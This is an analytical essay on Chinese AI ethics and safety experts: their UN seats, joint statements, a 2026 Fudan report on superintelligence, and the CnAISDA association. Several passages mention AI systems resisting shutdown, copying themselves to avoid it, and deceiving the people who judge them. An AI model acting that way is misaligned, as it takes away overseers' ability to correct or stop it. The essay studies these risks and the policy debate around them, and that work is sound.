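Yao's position is also more hopeful than Zeng's. Zeng thinks no one will ever build a mathematically safe AI, whereas Yao objects that the guarantees are missing now. Research might supply some of them, and under the Beijing statement that Yao signed, mathematical proof is one way for developers to show that a system is safe. Developers would still need a mathematical definition of safe behaviour, which nobody has yet.

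A year earlier, at the same conference, Yao had talked about a more ordinary problem, saying that AI had made data security 100 times harder to manage (Sun, 2024, *Advent of AI Makes Managing Data Security 100 Times Harder*). The figure is best read as emphasis, not a measurement.

### Zhang's case for spending on safety

In his own statements, Zhang focuses more on funding than on proofs. At Oxford he called it "crucial for governments and AI corporations to invest heavily" in frontier safety research and engineering. By spring 2024 he had also publicly supported setting aside a minimum share of AI research spending for safety, according to Concordia AI. That July he took part in Concordia AI's forum on frontier AI safety at the World AI Conference (Concordia AI, 2024).

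A required minimum for safety spending would help with the competition problem that Xue's public-good argument doesn't solve, because no company would fall behind by spending more on safety if its rivals had to spend the same. The minimum would be hard to enforce, however, because much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product. A company could meet the requirement by relabeling its existing work on reliability or content filters as safety research.

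Zhang himself proposed a smaller share than the one-third in the Oxford and Beijing statements, both of which he signed. Signing a joint statement therefore does not show that a scholar would choose every figure in it. Zhang's signatures are still strong evidence that he accepts the central claim, since he helped convene the meetings and has kept returning to them.

His institute, Tsinghua AIR, also promotes AI. According to an unsigned AIR paper on large models, true AGI might be ten or even twenty years away. The paper lists agents that plan tasks, write code and improve themselves from one version to the next among the main trends in the field. Such self-improvement is compatible with the Beijing red line if people approve each step, but an institute that studies these agents for industry will be under pressure to let them do more on their own.

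### Bias, privacy and jobs

Yao's remarks on data security come closest to the usual subjects of AI ethics. Data security overlaps with privacy, because a thief who steals medical records harms the patients. But privacy also covers what a hospital or government may do with records it holds securely, and in Sun's account Yao talks about protecting data, not limiting its use. Sun also reports Yao's calculation that if AI made everyone ten times as efficient, world output could rise from $100 trillion to $1,000 trillion. The calculation does not cover who would receive the extra income or whether everyone would still have a job.

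Zhang's statements on spending and his remarks at Oxford do not mention bias, privacy or jobs. This is weak evidence that he lacks interest in them, because most reports of his views on risk come from AI safety organisations, which have little reason to record his views on those subjects.

Both men have co-written or signed joint texts that do include such concerns. They co-wrote the *Science* paper, which includes reducing bias among its research problems. At Venice, Yao and the other signatories suggested that states could help establish ethical norms for AI engineers, who would have a personal duty to protect the public, as doctors and lawyers do. In London, the signatories wanted safeguards for users' privacy when developers monitor models for misuse. In each case, though, the ethical concern is a small part of a plan to prevent catastrophe. These texts give the one-community hypothesis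 some support, but less than Zeng's writing, which uses moral philosophy to explain the danger itself.

### The International AI Safety Report

Yao and Zhang also appear in the International AI Safety Report, a survey chaired by Bengio of research on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Governments agreed to commission it after the first AI safety summit, held in Britain in 2023. The first full edition involved 96 experts, including an advisory panel with members nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, according to DSIT's *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), the official Chinese summary from Britain's technology ministry.

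Zeng was the Chinese member of the panel in 2025. Yao and Zhang were senior advisers to the same edition, and Zhang also contributed to the 2026 edition. Bengio has final responsibility for the content, and the 2025 edition does not represent the views of any particular adviser, panel member or writer. Being named in the report is therefore better evidence of a scholar's standing in the field than of their views on whether AI could cause human extinction.

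China's representative in the seat that depended on nomination was the man with a long list of state ethics appointments. Yao and Zhang had roles that did not require them to represent a country. This is only one case, but the state may prefer delegates it has already appointed to other posts, while scientific organisers can more easily choose people for their research or contacts.

### Specialists at the top of the profession

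Yao and Zhang are a problem for the simplest version of the expert-pool hypothesis, in which a few well-connected people fill every seat. Both are eminent enough for almost any committee and have good contacts abroad. If rank and connections were all that mattered, they would probably be on the ethics committees too. The ministry may have wanted people with more policy experience, or the two men may have turned such posts down.

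The cases of Yao and Zhang also count against a strict form of the senior-overlap hypothesis. Overlapping membership is common among senior Chinese scholars who warn about catastrophe, as the four signatories from the Governance Committee show, but a computer scientist can become one of the country's leading voices on extreme risk through technical reputation and international meetings alone.

Yao and Zhang sign statements with Xue and Zeng and advise Xue's institute, so they can hardly see the people who write ethics rules as rivals. Their cases therefore don't show that China has a separate safety camp. The scholars differ mostly in expertise, with Yao studying whether anyone can prove that a system is safe and Xue focusing on which institution should require that proof.

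## Zhang Linghan and the Chinese seats on UN advisory bodies

Zhang Linghan is a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law in Beijing and advises two Chinese ministries. Unlike Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, she is not known for public warnings about catastrophe. She and Zeng Yi were the two Chinese members of the UN Advisory Body when it began work in October 2023. Zeng had spoken to the Security Council about extinction three months earlier. In 2026 the UN appointed two Chinese members to a new scientific panel, neither of them Zeng or Zhang.

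### Law, data and two ministries

According to the World Economic Forum's *Zhang Linghan*, Zhang studies the law on AI, algorithms, data and online platforms. This field covers questions such as who may collect personal data, what a platform owes its users, and who is responsible when an algorithm treats someone unfairly. Much of it is AI ethics in substance, because it concerns privacy, fairness and accountability.

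Zhang has spent years advising on Chinese legislation in these areas, and in 2024 she was lead drafter of a scholars' proposal for an AI law. She also sits on:

- the industry ministry's committee on information and communication technology;
- the Ministry of Public Security's advisory committee on cybersecurity law;
- the China Information Security Law Committee;
- the advisory board for the UN Development Programme's Human Development Report.

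Zhang belongs on the ethics side because of her research. None of these committees is an ethics committee by name. The industry ministry published the 2025 draft rules on ethics review, but her profile does not connect her or her committee with them. The committee at the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, deals with anquan mainly in the sense of security against attack.

Zhang's seats fit the expert-pool hypothesis only loosely. She has several official roles, but most of them require a lawyer who understands data and networks, so her field explains her appointments about as well as her connections do.

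### The Bletchley interview

China, the United States and other governments signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit. A week later, in Global Times' *Seeking AI cooperation within consensus* (2023), Zhang called the declaration an important step and said it proposed international mechanisms for cooperation, research, supervision and education on AI safety.

The Declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Zhang said that AI risks could cross borders and that people still understood the technology poorly, but in the published interview she did not mention catastrophe, extinction or loss of control. She was most specific about language, saying that developers of Chinese chatbots need to screen ambiguous and sarcastic content and filter out slang that may be discriminatory or insulting. She added that a model working mainly in English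 may get the meaning wrong when it translates.

Global Times also asked Zhang about a remark in TIME that people in China expressed concern about advanced AI less often than people in the West. She replied that China was still a "follower" in the AI industry, which made the Western concern easier to understand. Presumably she meant that the countries with the most advanced systems meet new dangers first. She argued that China did take anquan seriously, citing its laws and regulations on data security, recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. These rules do not show, however, that Chinese regulators were worried about extinction.

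Her explanation is plausible for 2023, though it leaves out the Chinese scientists who were already worried. Zeng, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin had signed the Oxford statement on existential risk nine days before the interview appeared. Her explanation has also become less convincing as Chinese developers have caught up.

The newspaper brought up a call by Chinese and Western scientists, almost certainly the Oxford statement, for an international regulator and compulsory registration of advanced systems. Zhang neither supported nor rejected it. She said it was too early to know what kind of regulator was possible, and that mechanisms under the UN were the most likely to win agreement. Her fellow UN adviser Zeng had signed the statement, so the two Chinese members took different public positions on it within days.

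The Chinese newspaper Global Times reported that Zhang was honoured "to represent China" on the UN body. Members served in a personal capacity, so she did not formally represent the country. The words may be the reporter's rather than Zhang's, but they suggest that the newspaper saw little difference between an independent expert and a national delegate.

### IDAIS lists and a later report

Zhang is not on any of the four signatory lists IDAIS published for its meetings from Oxford in 2023 to Shanghai in 2025. It is unclear whether she signed the 2026 London statement, since Tsinghua University names only the four founders. Her absence from the earlier lists is weak evidence about her views, because the organisers may never have invited her.

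In late 2025 Zhang was one of many contributors to the World Internet Conference report by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, so the report is poor evidence of her own position. She may well have said more in Chinese about extreme risk.

The list of contributors is more useful as evidence of how experts get invited. Besides Zeng and Zhang, it includes three former members of the UN Advisory Body: Wendy Hall of the University of Southampton, Anna Abramova of the Moscow State Institute of International Relations, and Jimena Sofía Viveros Álvarez of the company IQuilibriumAI. Five of the body's 39 members contributed to a report that Zeng co-led. He probably met some of them through the UN, and one appointment may have led to the next. The overlap includes foreign experts as well as Chinese ones, so it could have arisen without a Chinese ministry repeatedly choosing the same people.

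### How the Secretary-General chose 39 advisers

Candidates for the UN Advisory Body came from member states' nominations and an open call. The Secretary-General chose from the combined list and aimed for a balance of sex, age, region and expertise, according to the terms of reference in the Chinese edition of the final report. The terms do not show whether Beijing nominated Zeng and Zhang or they applied themselves, so their seats alone cannot establish whom the Chinese government preferred. Seats on the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel are clearer evidence, because Bengio (2026) lists the panel's members as nominees.

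Seeking balance, the UN appointed members from both English-speaking camps. One was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter that March. Another was Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist known for finding racist and sexist material in AI training data. The UN could cover both concerns by appointing different people, and it was evidently not looking for people who already combined them. The contrast between Zeng and Zhang may be a small example of this approach.

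### What the final report says about catastrophe

The UN Advisory Body said its report would concentrate on near-term opportunities and risks. It mentioned that some people had raised extinction during its consultations, while others, at the opposite extreme, expected AI to provide "boundless goods". A footnote there cites the one-sentence statement on extinction that Zeng had signed in 2023. The members said they did not know which future was more likely.

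They sorted risks by who or what could be harmed: individuals, politics and society, the economy, or the environment. Their examples include discrimination, surveillance, unfair trials, deepfakes and the concentration of economic power. Chemical, biological and nuclear systems appear once, in an item on people's health and safety. Extinction and the permanent loss of human control are not on the list.

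This method works well for present harms. A government that asks who is at risk may notice that an automated border check works badly for migrants, or that children cannot meaningfully consent to the use of their data. The method is much less helpful for extinction, because everyone is at risk and the people who would lose the most include future generations, whom no government can consult.

The body also commissioned a poll of 348 AI experts from 68 countries in May 2024. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that AI's harms would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. The table gives the shares who were concerned or very concerned about particular harms.

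| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to the reliability of information | 78% |
| Use by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality, including concentrated wealth and power | 74% |
| Malicious use by non-state groups | 72% |
| Discrimination and disenfranchisement | 67% |
| Use by states in ways that harm individuals | 65% |
| Unintended harms from AI (two questions) | Under 50% |

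An accidental loss of control would belong in the last row. But the low figure does not show that most experts dismissed the danger, because someone who expects a catastrophe in ten years could reasonably not be worried about the next 18 months. The sample was also not random. The organisers drew the invitation list from the networks of the body and the UN technology envoy, then added other experts to make it more representative.

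The report came closest to the concerns of IDAIS in its discussion of a possible international AI agency. Zhang had told Global Times that the results on a future global institution would be announced at the 2024 Summit of the Future. The body decided not to recommend an agency with monitoring and enforcement powers. It said that nobody had yet made the case for one and that governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation.

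However, the advisory body said it might reconsider an agency if it appeared that someone was developing an uncontrollable AI system, if systems were deployed that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, or if there was any sign of superintelligence, which the members said did not exist in current systems. The agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents, check whether countries were keeping their promises and coordinate emergency responses.

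The members warned that a response might come too late if governments waited for a threat to emerge, yet they also proposed waiting to create the agency. In the meantime, they wanted experts to watch for the triggers. That could work if the signs appeared years in advance and governments agreed on what they meant. It would fail if a laboratory kept a dangerous system secret, or if negotiating a treaty took longer than building the system.

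The report covers both present harms and catastrophic risk, but very unequally. Its seven recommendations all concern shared knowledge, standards, data, funding and coordination. Zhang's expertise in data law would have been useful for the proposed framework on training data, and the possible triggers fit Zeng's warnings, but the report does not identify who wrote each part.

### The Scientific Panel of 2026

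One of the seven recommendations became the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly approved its 40 members on 13 February 2026, Beijing time. The two from China were Wang Jian and Song Haitao, according to Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Global Top 40! United Nations Announces Membership List* (2026).

| | UN Advisory Body | Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Source of candidates | State nominations and an open call | Open call |
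| Final decision | Secretary-General | General Assembly, on the Secretary-General's list |
| Task | Recommend how to govern AI | Assess evidence without prescribing policy |
| Chinese members | Zeng Yi (brain-inspired AI), Zhang Linghan (law) | Wang Jian (cloud computing), Song Haitao (robotics and standards) |

**Song Haitao** is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which he set up in 2019 with support from the city government and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The institute is separate from Zhou Bowen's Shanghai AI Laboratory. It has helped start more than 20 technology companies, and Song's team has worked on over 100 technical standards. He also co-leads a national standards group on humanoid robots.

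A centre that Song leads contributed to proposed international safety requirements for humanoid robots, which is the closest thing to safety work in the university's account. These requirements may prevent serious accidents, such as a robot crushing a worker's hand. This is anquan in the sense of safety, but it has little to do with AI that escapes human control.

**Wang Jian** founded Alibaba Cloud, the Chinese internet company's computing arm, and now directs ZJ Lab. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) describes his long involvement in cloud computing and its industrial uses in a single sentence. It mentions no work on ethics or catastrophic risk, but he may have done some that such a short description left out.

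Fudan University treats the two men's participation as a sign of China's engagement with the UN, as Global Times did with Zhang's, although they too serve as individuals.

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Fudan University, it covers privacy, discrimination, children's rights and the harm that deepfakes do to women and children. It also describes AI agents as a turning point, because they can act in the world with little supervision, and lists loss of control among the dangers. It describes models from Chinese developers such as Qwen and DeepSeek as an important force among open-weight systems, so China looks less like the "follower" Zhang described in 2023.

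The panel was more direct about control than the UN Advisory Body had been. According to the news outlet Rudaw, it found no scientific guarantee that AI would stay under human control, and said some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. In 2024 uncontrollable AI had been a possible reason for future action, but now a UN body was reporting early evidence of the problem. Resisting a shutdown falls far short of permanently escaping control, however, and the panel had only a few months to prepare its report. It listed chemical and biological misuse among the areas where evidence was lacking. Military AI, which the UN Advisory Body had discussed at length, was outside the panel's mandate.

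Guterres set a much higher goal in February, when he said the panel aimed to "make human control a technical reality", according to AFP's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI as leaders weigh message* (2026). A panel that reviews research can help governments see whether human control is possible, but engineers would have to achieve it.

### Whether the pool has widened

The UN has filled four Chinese seats on these two bodies with four different people. This counts against the simplest version of the expert-pool hypothesis, in which the same few scholars get every appointment. Of the four, only Zeng is known both for holding ethics posts and for warning of extinction, so the UN did not require a background in both areas.

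But the absence of repeats is only weak evidence that the pool of Chinese experts is large. If the UN picked two people at random from a pool of ten, and later picked two more from the same ten, the chance of no repeats would be 28 in 45, or about 62%. With a pool of 100, it would be about 96%, only about one and a half times as high.

Real appointments are not random. Zeng's absence in 2026 would be more surprising if he had been the automatic first choice for any Chinese seat. But he may not have applied, or the UN may have wanted new people. The two bodies also had different jobs, and a panel that assesses AI's effects on science and industry has good reasons to include specialists in cloud computing and robotics.

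Even with the new names, it is also unclear how close the pool is to the state. Song's institute depends partly on a city government, and he helps lead a national standards group. Wang belongs to a national academy. Both men had high rank and strong institutions behind them, which under the expert-pool hypothesis should matter more than publications on ethics or catastrophe. The pool could be larger than the 2023 appointments implied and still consist mostly of people officials already know. The names of Chinese applicants the UN turned down would be much better evidence of the pool's size than those of the four it accepted.

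## Ethics specialists and the 2026 Fudan report on superintelligence

If the one-community hypothesis is right, specialists in AI ethics should also write about loss of control, whether or not they hold a national post. Three such specialists are the roboticist Chen Xiaoping and the philosophers Duan Weiwen and Yang Qingfeng. Yang led a Fudan University report on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and Duan was one of its advisers. The Chen cited here is Chen Danni, not Chen Xiaoping.

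### Chen Xiaoping and the risks of applications

Chen Xiaoping, an engineer who later took up ethics, directs the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, where he built a home service robot called KeJia. In 2018 the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI), the country's only state-level AI association, appointed him to set up its ethics committee, according to Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019). The committee planned to start with data services, medicine, self-driving vehicles, smart manufacturing and robots that look after older people, according to Xinhua's *AI association to draft ethics guidelines* (2019).

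Chen's main questions were about AI's effects on society. He asked how to weigh the gains from automation against the harm to people who lose their jobs, what responsibilities come with using more powerful AI, and how AI could help with an ageing population and unequal resources. He told Xinhua that he wanted guidelines on three levels: a lasting mission for AI, ethical rules that follow from it, and compulsory standards for each application.

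In the South China Morning Post's *China's top AI scientist drives development of ethical guidelines*, Chen contrasted AI with gene editing and said that most of AI's risks came from its applications, not from the technology itself. This is true of a care robot that could injure a patient when used for lifting, but less true of a model that acquires the wrong goals in training, because that fault exists before anyone chooses an application. Many safety researchers worry most about this kind of fault, so they would disagree with Chen about where to look for danger.

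But he made the remark in January 2019 and may have changed his mind. He also thought ethics research was worthwhile for technologies that might be in wide use within 10 or 20 years. Superintelligence is a much stronger candidate now than it was in 2019, when it was doubtful.

### Duan Weiwen and Yang Qingfeng

Duan is a research fellow at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. According to his biography in the Fudan report, he studies the philosophy and ethics of science and technology, and the social and ethical questions AI raises. He also contributed to the World Internet Conference report that Zeng Yi co-led. These roles are little evidence of his own view of extinction.

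Yang has made his views much clearer. He works at Fudan's Institute of Technology Ethics for Human Future, where he mainly asks whether superintelligence would be a better tool or a new kind of being that people would need to relate to in a new way. In April 2025 he led *ASI: Minority Report* (Yang, 2025), which argued that superintelligence was an approaching, practical problem. Its title reflected how few people agreed. The report covered dangers including the collapse of human civilisation and a system that copies itself to avoid being shut down. It came out more than a year before Xi Jinping's first known reference to losing control of AI, so Yang was not simply repeating the leader's public position.

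FAR.AI lists none of the three among the signatories for the IDAIS meetings up to Venice in 2024, or among the Chinese signatories in Shanghai in 2025. It is unclear whether they have signed any of the big open letters, such as the October 2025 statement calling for a halt to superintelligence, which had more than 130,000 signatures by February 2026.

### Two definitions of superintelligence

The Fudan report came out at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, according to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026). Yang and colleagues define ASI as AI that significantly surpasses people in key kinds of thinking and action, such as scientific discovery and strategic planning, and can affect the world through networks, robots, financial systems and infrastructure. The ethical question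 ASI raises is whether humanity can keep overall control.

Their second definition is about the nature of ASI. In the introduction and glossary, they describe a move towards treating it as having first-person experience, self-awareness and an urge to preserve itself.

A machine could satisfy the first definition without satisfying the second. A system with no inner life could still outplan every government, and it might resist shutdown merely because it cannot finish its task once it is off. Catastrophic risk therefore depends only on the first definition. The second matters for whether people could have obligations to a machine, a question that underlies much of the report.

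### From measurable risk to "spherical risk"

Yang and colleagues describe ordinary risk management as identifying a danger, then measuring it, then governing it. They think this method relies on three assumptions that superintelligence will break: that AI develops continuously from today's systems, that it remains a tool, and that people can sort it into levels of capability and risk. They argue that once AI reshapes the people who use it, its risks have no clear boundaries and nobody can estimate their probability.

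They replace this picture with one from the German philosopher Peter Sloterdijk, who holds that people become who they are inside shared spaces, or "spheres". A couple forms a bubble, a nation forms a globe, and modern society resembles foam, with people close together but separate. AI creates new spheres, and "spherical risk" is the tension and instability inside them.

Yang and colleagues' main example is a 36-year-old American who took his own life in 2025, about two months after becoming emotionally attached to Google's Gemini chatbot. His father has sued Google. They describe a distorted bubble in which the chatbot took the place of a partner but could not accept a partner's responsibilities.

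The case is a good reason to study relationships with AI, but it is much weaker evidence about superintelligence because the chatbot was an ordinary product of 2025. Yang and colleagues deny that AI develops continuously towards ASI, yet they use a present-day system to show how ASI would change risk. The problem is clearer in the Chinese edition, which separates the "empirical" risks of current AI, such as misinformation and deception, from the "ontological" risks of ASI, which concern how people exist. A chatbot that manipulates its user seems to belong in the first group.

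The argument about probability is not decisive either. The framework from Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory sets red lines for what a model can do, and a developer can stop at a red line without knowing the odds of disaster. Yang and colleagues say this framework works for ordinary AI but fails for AGI and ASI. They point to the European Union's delay in setting technical standards for high-risk systems, but the delay may only show that standards bodies are slow.

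Readers of the English edition could also misunderstand the word "existential" in its key points, which describe ASI risk as "a spherical risk of an existential nature". In AI safety, an existential risk is one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The Chinese word is 生存论, a term from the philosophy of human existence, so the sentence is about how people live rather than whether they survive. *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025) draws the same distinction, between the "existential problem" of philosophers and the "catastrophic risk" that scientists discuss.

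The 2026 report mentions loss of control and AI that copies itself. Unlike the *Science* paper that Xue Lan co-wrote, it doesn't explain step by step how losing control could lead to mass death.

### A contract with machines

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues propose "intelligent contract ethics", a set of agreements between people and AI that both sides can revise. They begin with Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought people gave up some of their freedom to a ruler to escape violence. They also use Goethe's Faust, who trades his soul for power, as a warning to people who trade their judgement for productivity. They borrow the American philosopher Thomas Scanlon's idea of blame, which would entitle the public to hold an AI system and the companies behind it to account.

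The practical version is a cycle with five stages:

1. The system watches its own interactions for situations that its ethical rules may not cover.
2. It measures "moral friction", a score for how poorly it predicts what is in front of it.
3. If the score is too high, it isolates the conflicting instructions using a logic in which a statement can be true, false, both or neither.
4. It suspends its decision and sends a report to a committee of philosophers, lawyers, AI scientists and members of the public.
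5. The committee's ruling becomes a new rule for the system.

An appendix has sample code for the second stage. For each piece of text, the program compares the probability *p* that the current model gave it with the probability *q* from an ideal reference model. It then adds up the differences:

friction = Σ (log *q* − log *p*)

A total above 0.5 triggers a review, which is far too low a threshold for ordinary use. If the current model gives a single word a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.9, the natural logs of those probabilities already differ by about 0.59. Engineers could raise the threshold, but the formula would still measure surprise rather than moral difficulty. It could give a high score to a harmless message in an unfamiliar dialect and a very low score to a fluent request for help with a fraud.

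The committee stage is too slow for emergencies. In one of the report's examples, a system must enter a home to save someone but must also respect the occupant's privacy. A person in danger cannot wait for a committee to meet. The whole cycle also depends on the system reporting its conflicts and stopping, which people could not take for granted with a superintelligence.

For the longer term, Yang and colleagues propose an "Ethicist AI" to arbitrate when the contract is unclear. It would map agreement and disagreement in moral opinion, look for compromises that no party could improve on by acting alone, and call everyone together to renegotiate when the contract stopped working. A person who had refused all AI enhancement would have the same vote as an ASI. They argue that without equal votes the contract would be a command, which depends on force, and that an ASI would have no reason to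 obey because it would be far stronger than people.

This is a good reason not to rely on commands, but it applies to contracts too. Yang and colleagues point out that a state may leave an alliance once it becomes strong enough, and an ASI could do the same. They hope to avoid this with a "positive" contract, which the parties join to pursue a good life, not out of necessity. They do not explain why an ASI would want the good life that people have in mind. An ASI that could copy itself might also claim a vote for every copy. Equal votes are also hard to reconcile with the earlier part of the plan, in which a human committee makes the final decisions.

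### Advisers, references and alignment research

The report had 12 writers, including four students. Its nine expert advisers came from philosophy, law, technical standards and media studies. They included Duan and Zhang Ping, a law professor who directs a centre for AI safety and governance at Peking University. Two scientific advisers worked on language processing and robotics. So concern about superintelligence extends to people far less prominent than the professors with UN seats, as the one-community hypothesis predicts.

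However, none of the writers or advisers is among the Chinese signatories of the first four IDAIS statements. Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong both work at Fudan and signed the 2025 Shanghai statement, but neither has a listed role in the report. None of the report's 56 references is an IDAIS statement. Yang and colleagues mention the idea of AI safety as a global public good but credit it to the Shanghai AI Laboratory. This is some evidence of separate professional circles, though not of hostility between them.

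The report otherwise cites a broad range of sources, including the 2023 pause letter, the International AI Safety Report, Stuart Russell's book on keeping control of AI, and philosophers such as Sloterdijk, Scanlon and Luciano Floridi. An appendix lists AI ethics rules from around the world, including two sets from China, but not the Governance Committee's 2021 Ethical Norms.

Yang and colleagues use tools from technical alignment research more than they engage with its arguments. They would start their system with two public datasets, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University, which together contain about 330,000 human comparisons of AI answers. But they do not discuss Zeng and Andrew Yao's worry that a capable system could deceive the people who judge it. Russell's book appears only in the bibliography. Yoshua Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without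 pursuing goals of its own. Yang and colleagues call this approach idealised and then turn to their own.

A table in the Fudan report shows how much the ethics specialists' views differ from those of alignment researchers. It sorts ethical issues by their effect on innovation, since the stated purpose of the analysis is to help make China strong in science and technology. The table groups value alignment with privacy, as problems that engineers can solve and that are unlikely to cause a social crisis, whereas many safety researchers believe that a failure of alignment could kill everyone. The report's account of superintelligence risk therefore comes mainly from philosophy, with technical measures added to its proposed remedy.

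### Shutting down a superintelligence

Yang's views are closest to those of the IDAIS signatories on shutdown. His 2025 article on catastrophic risk reviews several technical solutions, including using weaker systems to align a stronger one, which he thinks requires the weak to defeat the strong. He then proposes a principle from moral philosophy, that a superintelligence should treat humans as ends. Under this principle, it should shut down if people ordered it to, without copying itself or trying to talk them out of it.

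The scientists at IDAIS feared the same behaviour. In Oxford they wanted governments to be able to shut down a dangerous system and all its copies, and in Beijing they drew a red line against AI that copies itself without human approval. Yang places the duty on the machine, whereas the signatories placed it on governments and developers, who would have to show that a system was safe.

Yang's principle describes how a safe superintelligence would behave, but not how anyone could build one or check that it had accepted the principle. It is also not clear that treating people as ends requires obeying them. A system running a hospital might believe that shutting down would harm patients, and on many accounts of morality, giving people honest reasons to reconsider is a way of respecting them. Yang could reply that nobody can safely argue with a mind so much better at persuasion. This reply is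 strong, but it rests more on the danger of manipulation than on the principle itself.

### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Chen Yun, a political scientist at Fudan and not an ethicist by profession, wants a new "renaissance" that goes beyond the two extreme stories of technological utopia and doomsday. This position, set out in *AI时代的数智治理*, an article on AI and human values, is milder than that of some English-speaking critics of the pause letter, who thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms. A person can dislike doomsday stories without thinking that research on extinction harms other work.

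Yang and colleagues mention an unnamed, more sceptical group who regard superintelligence as rhetoric or propaganda. Anyone who believed that would have good reason to call superintelligence a distraction, and could criticise the Fudan report on those grounds. Much of the report concerns a future contract between people and an ASI, while the one death it examines involved a chatbot that millions of people could already use.

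A companion volume to the report replies that opaque systems, unequal power over algorithms and the weakening of human autonomy will grow worse in the age of AGI rather than disappear as AI improves. If so, working on these problems now also helps prepare for AGI. This argument is convincing for harms that grow with capability, but it does not settle how to divide limited money and time between protecting a chatbot's users today and guarding against a system that might escape control in ten years.

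Cao Jianfeng, a legal scholar who advised on the Fudan report and sits on the CAAI's AI ethics and governance committee, treats frontier safety as part of AI ethics. In *2026大模型伦理深度观察* (Cao, 2026), he lists four core issues in the ethics of large models: understanding how they reach decisions, aligning them with human values, developing frontier models safely, and deciding whether AI might deserve moral consideration. He was writing for himself, not for the committee. Seven years earlier, Chen Xiaoping had planned to start the CAAI's ethics work with subjects such as medicine, driverless cars and care robots.

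## The China AI Safety and Development Association and how experts are chosen

CnAISDA brings together several of the scholars already discussed, including Xue Lan, Zeng Yi, Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen. The fullest account of its origins is the June 2025 Carnegie study by Singer and colleagues, who drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. They describe its founders as policy entrepreneurs, people who use their expertise and contacts to turn an idea into government policy. CnAISDA's history helps explain why China keeps turning to the same few experts on AI risk.

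### From Bletchley to Paris

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. China sent academics, led by a vice-minister of science, to the summit. But it was not among the governments that agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to build a network of such institutes, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025). A few Chinese experts attended some sessions when the ten-member network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, but China was not a member. Scholars who wanted China to take part could now argue that it needed its own institute.

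The idea had surfaced publicly in June 2024 at BAAI's annual conference, where several Chinese panellists responded warmly when Max Tegmark raised it. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role, and people put up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that June. In September he showed the UN a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which is also the literal meaning of CnAISDA's Chinese name. Yet CnAISDA listed Zeng's older employer, the Institute of Automation, as a member but not his new institute, Beijing-AISI.

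CnAISDA first appeared publicly in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Xue's institute at Tsinghua (I-AIIG) and Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute hosted the event. Some accounts date the launch to June, perhaps because Carnegie published its study that month, but both Carnegie and CnAISDA's own description give February.

### Why Tsinghua is at the centre

Eight institutions founded CnAISDA. Six of them are Tsinghua, Peking University, BAAI, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation. The other two are under the industry ministry: the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) and CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology.

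Most of the association's members already had a record in the field. In October 2024, Elmgren and Guest searched public sources for Chinese institutions doing work similar to that of the British and American institutes (*Chinese AISI Counterparts*). Of their five most promising candidates, CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory became members, and I-AIIG is part of Tsinghua, which is also a member. Only TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards, did not join.

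CCID's inclusion is harder to explain because it has little connection to AI. It coordinates more than 20 industry bodies, including the semiconductor association, and some of its work serves the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support, or represent development interests among members who care more about safety.

CnAISDA uses a Tsinghua address and telephone number. Singer and colleagues say Tsinghua has a central role because Chinese academics often carry policy ideas to the leadership and the university has particularly good connections with officials. They also cite its long experience of working with foreigners, since it began under American educational influence and still has many partners abroad.

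It also employs Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. She leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has held 14 rounds of talks on AI with the Brookings Institution since October 2019, according to CISS (2026). In 2019 she led work on AI principles that included keeping AI safe and controllable. When CnAISDA launched, she presented it to foreigners as China's counterpart to their institutes, although its website did not mention her.

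Fu is honorary chair of I-AIIG, where Xue is dean and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin sit on the academic committee. A foreign organiser looking for a Turing Award winner, a former diplomat and a State Council adviser can therefore find all three through one university institute.

### Official support, but no known budget

Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support", but did not say which part of the government. Singer and colleagues thought it might be the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs one of the NDRC's centres, told a session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that the founding institutions had the government's support. Concordia AI called this the first public confirmation by an official. Huo's statement fits the guess about the NDRC, but "support" could mean anything from permission to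 funding.

Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. Singer and colleagues found no sign that CnAISDA had its own staff, research teams or budget, and its website was only in English. The same three researchers reported little change later in 2025, in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. CnAISDA represents China abroad and advises the government. It does not test models itself, but some of its members do so under their own names.

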